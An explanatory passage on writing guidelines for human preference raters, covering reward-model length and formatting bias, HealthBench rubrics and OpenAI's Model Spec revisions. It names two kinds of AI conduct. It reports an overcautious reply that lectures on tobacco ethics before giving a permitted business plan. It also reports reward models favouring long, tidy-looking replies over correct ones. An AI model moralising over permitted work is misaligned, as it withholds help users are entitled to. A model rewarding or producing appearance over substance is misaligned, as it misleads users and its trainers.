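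The researchers also trained a reward model that writes a critique of the replies before scoring them. They gave it a short version of the scoring guidelines and trained it to match both the raters' helpfulness scores and their preferences. It was right 84.2% of the time on one public test and 75.1% on another, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best ordinary models. The extra information may have helped, but the researchers also started from a different language model, one trained to reason. Each judgment took more than a hundred times as much computing.

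An assistant's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult real requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 after training with one of the ordinary reward models. The labels were clearly useful, but the researchers had no comparison group that judged the same pairs with only a short question, so the result doesn't show how much the scores, rankings and reasons contributed.

The data suggests that the written rules failed to control the influence of length. Raters were supposed to ignore length unless the replies were otherwise tied, and then to lean towards the shorter one. The reward model trained on the English data picked a short good reply over a short bad one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the bad reply was long. For the model trained on the other languages, the figure fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

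Both groups of raters had nearly the same guidelines, but they worked for different vendors and judged different requests. The English raters mostly recorded clear preferences, while the multilingual raters hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to make stronger judgments, or that the multilingual requests were easier. Either way, the guidelines' rule about length didn't ensure that the reward model would ignore length.

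For coding tasks, the researchers also told raters to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. A reward model trained only on those labels was right 94.0% of the time when the better reply was also longer or more heavily formatted. When the worse reply was longer or more heavily formatted, the model was right 52.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to the style guidance, which may also partly explain the low one. Programmers do want readable code, but the model seems to have learned to favor replies that look thorough.

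Designers can use the written reasons to notice such problems. About half (49.4%) contained words related to correctness, rising to 62.4% for science and engineering. Nearly a third (31.2%) mentioned length or detail, a high share for something that should matter only in a tie. Some of those raters may have written "thorough" to praise a complete answer, so someone would have to read the reasons, not just count words.

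### Criteria for a single request

Experts can instead write criteria for each request. OpenAI did this in 2025 for HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test and wrote scoring criteria, or rubrics, for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative for things a reply shouldn't do. A language model then checks which criteria a reply meets.

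A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this. The criteria and points are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can strain the kidneys | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor first | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Asks which tablets the person takes | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Assures the reader that a few days' use is fine for everyone | −9 | 0 | −9 |
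| **Total, out of a possible 20** | | **16** | **−7** |

A rater with no medical training could fill in the last two columns. The physician has already decided that the reassurance is dangerous, so the rater only has to notice it. A response also earns points for asking which tablets the person takes, which partly makes up for the physician not knowing this particular patient.

The drawback is that raters can give credit only for what the rubric's author anticipated. An answer that suggested a safer painkiller would get no credit for it under this rubric. A designer could catch such cases by adding an overall preference question, which NVIDIA and the Sparrow team used for other purposes.

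Written rules are supposed to suit frequent cases, and even a rubric for a single request can be used often, because it is applied to each answer. If a company needs to compare two answers once, the physician might as well choose one. But if it wants to test every new model on the same question, or train an assistant that produces hundreds of answers to it, the physician can spend half an hour writing a rubric that is then used to rate all of those answers. Lambert's textbook covers rubrics as prompt-specific AI feedback for training, where the expert writes the criteria and a language model does the rating.

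HealthBench's results show that rubrics can expose weaknesses that an average hides. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. These results are for models from 2025. Because they come from a test, they don't show whether an assistant trained on such rubrics would serve patients better than one trained on physicians' preferences.

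### Worked cases as precedents

OpenAI has compared its Model Spec to both a constitution and case law. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a written constitution can't anticipate every case, so a working system also needs explicit rulings. The Spec's rulings are short examples, often about a request near the boundary of a principle, and usually with one reply that complies and one that doesn't.

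In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply provides the plan. The other insists on discussing the ethics of tobacco first, which OpenAI counts as violating its principle of assuming good intentions. A rater who had read only the principle might have approved of the second reply as responsible. After reading the example, the rater knows to prefer the first and can apply the same reasoning to a casino or a distillery.

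Raters learn little from a case with an obvious answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples in the latest Model Spec because their answers are overdetermined and don't help with hard cases. The two ibuprofen answers would be a better case for raters, because explaining why they should prefer the short one would show them how to judge other warm but mistaken replies.

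The evidence for teaching raters with cases is indirect. Annotated pictures reduced severe errors in the surgical-image experiment when extra text had not. However, crowdworkers who saw similar sample questions wrote similar questions themselves. Together, these findings favour a varied collection of cases, perhaps with software that shows each rater the few most like the comparison they are judging. Raters could also record which case they relied on. The reward model would still receive only an ordinary preference label, but the designers would learn which cases raters were applying too broadly.

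### Revising the rules after disagreements

Designers can find the cases that need a ruling by giving the same comparisons to several raters and looking at where they disagree. The raters' written reasons help show whether a disagreement comes from an ambiguous rule, a missed error, or a difference in taste. Someone with authority should settle ambiguous rules in the guidelines, but a ruling wouldn't fix missed errors or differences in taste.

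NVIDIA's guidelines seem to have improved in this way. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, raters must consider previous turns of the conversation and look for contradictions and unexplained changes of style, which settles the earlier confusion about coherence scores. Raters can also flag a request that nobody should rate. Scale AI, the vendor that supplies the raters, runs discussion channels with trained moderators.

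The researchers also exclude pairs with large disagreements, which are some of the most useful evidence, because they think the task was too subjective or raters missed something important. Excluding these pairs makes the training data cleaner, but someone should read the raters' reasons first, because the two problems need different responses.

OpenAI revises its Model Spec partly in response to "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior". It was pleasantly surprised by how often its staff could agree once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. Precise wording can probably help raters in the same way. But agreement among staff isn't evidence about what users want, and a company could settle every dispute in its own favour.

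Revising the guidelines also leaves a project with labels made under different rules. If a ruling in March changes how raters treat clarifying questions, the January labels will still train the reward model on the old policy. A designer can record which version of the guidelines each label was made under and have raters redo the affected comparisons. This is another drawback of writing rules late, and a reason to begin with a small batch that the company expects to discard.

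### A public statement of principles

A company can also give raters the document it publishes to explain how its models should behave. In May 2024, OpenAI said it intended to use the Model Spec as guidelines for "researchers and AI trainers" working on RLHF. These trainers would have read broad objectives, firmer rules and adjustable defaults, with examples like the Valentine's card. OpenAI also planned to explore how far its models could learn directly from the document, rather than through trainers' labels.

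OpenAI has since described the readers of its *Model Spec* differently. Apart from an introduction and some marked commentary, the 2025 version consists of direct instructions to the model. In March 2026, the company named people as the primary audience, listing employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not raters.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had described sections on a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default manner and on formatting, including neat bullet points. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around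 Five Core Values* (2026). Firmer defaults remain, such as approaching questions objectively and not telling users what they seem to want to hear.

Newsroom America, OpenAI's long account from March, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) don't mention human raters. The 2024 announcement only states an intention, so it doesn't establish that raters use the document now. Constantin reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the values and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect them.

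The revision fits the theory of rules and standards fairly well. Users' tastes in style vary, so a fixed rule about bullet points will be wrong for many of them. Safety boundaries apply to everyone and come up repeatedly, so they are worth writing down. Some rules also become unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but they now learn to do this in training.

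If raters did use the new edition, they would have to judge style without much help. A rater who doesn't know a user's taste can't adapt to it, and might fall back on the familiar preference for long, tidy answers. OpenAI has added guidance on how its models should use past conversations and memories, and raters would need to see some of the same context. They would also need to know what counts as style. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI retired "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style, which he says they are not.

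OpenAI has argued against relying on a few broad values. In its March account, it warned that if the only rule is "be helpful and safe", the model decides which content to refuse, and people have no way to debate what it should refuse. Raters with minimal instructions likewise decide for themselves, without a specific rule that others can debate. But OpenAI also accepts that rules can't capture everything that matters, such as how well a model expresses uncertainty.

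One passage in the new edition, which Mowshowitz quotes, comes close to describing the user's informed interest. OpenAI wants the model to consider both what the user seems to want now and "how the user might respond to relevant information". For example, someone who asks for help with an angry email might regret sending it. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user's later view as a decision the user has already made. Raters could follow the same principle by preferring a reply that writes the angry email and mentions the likely consequences to one that quietly writes a polite email, even if they think the sender would be better off with the polite one.
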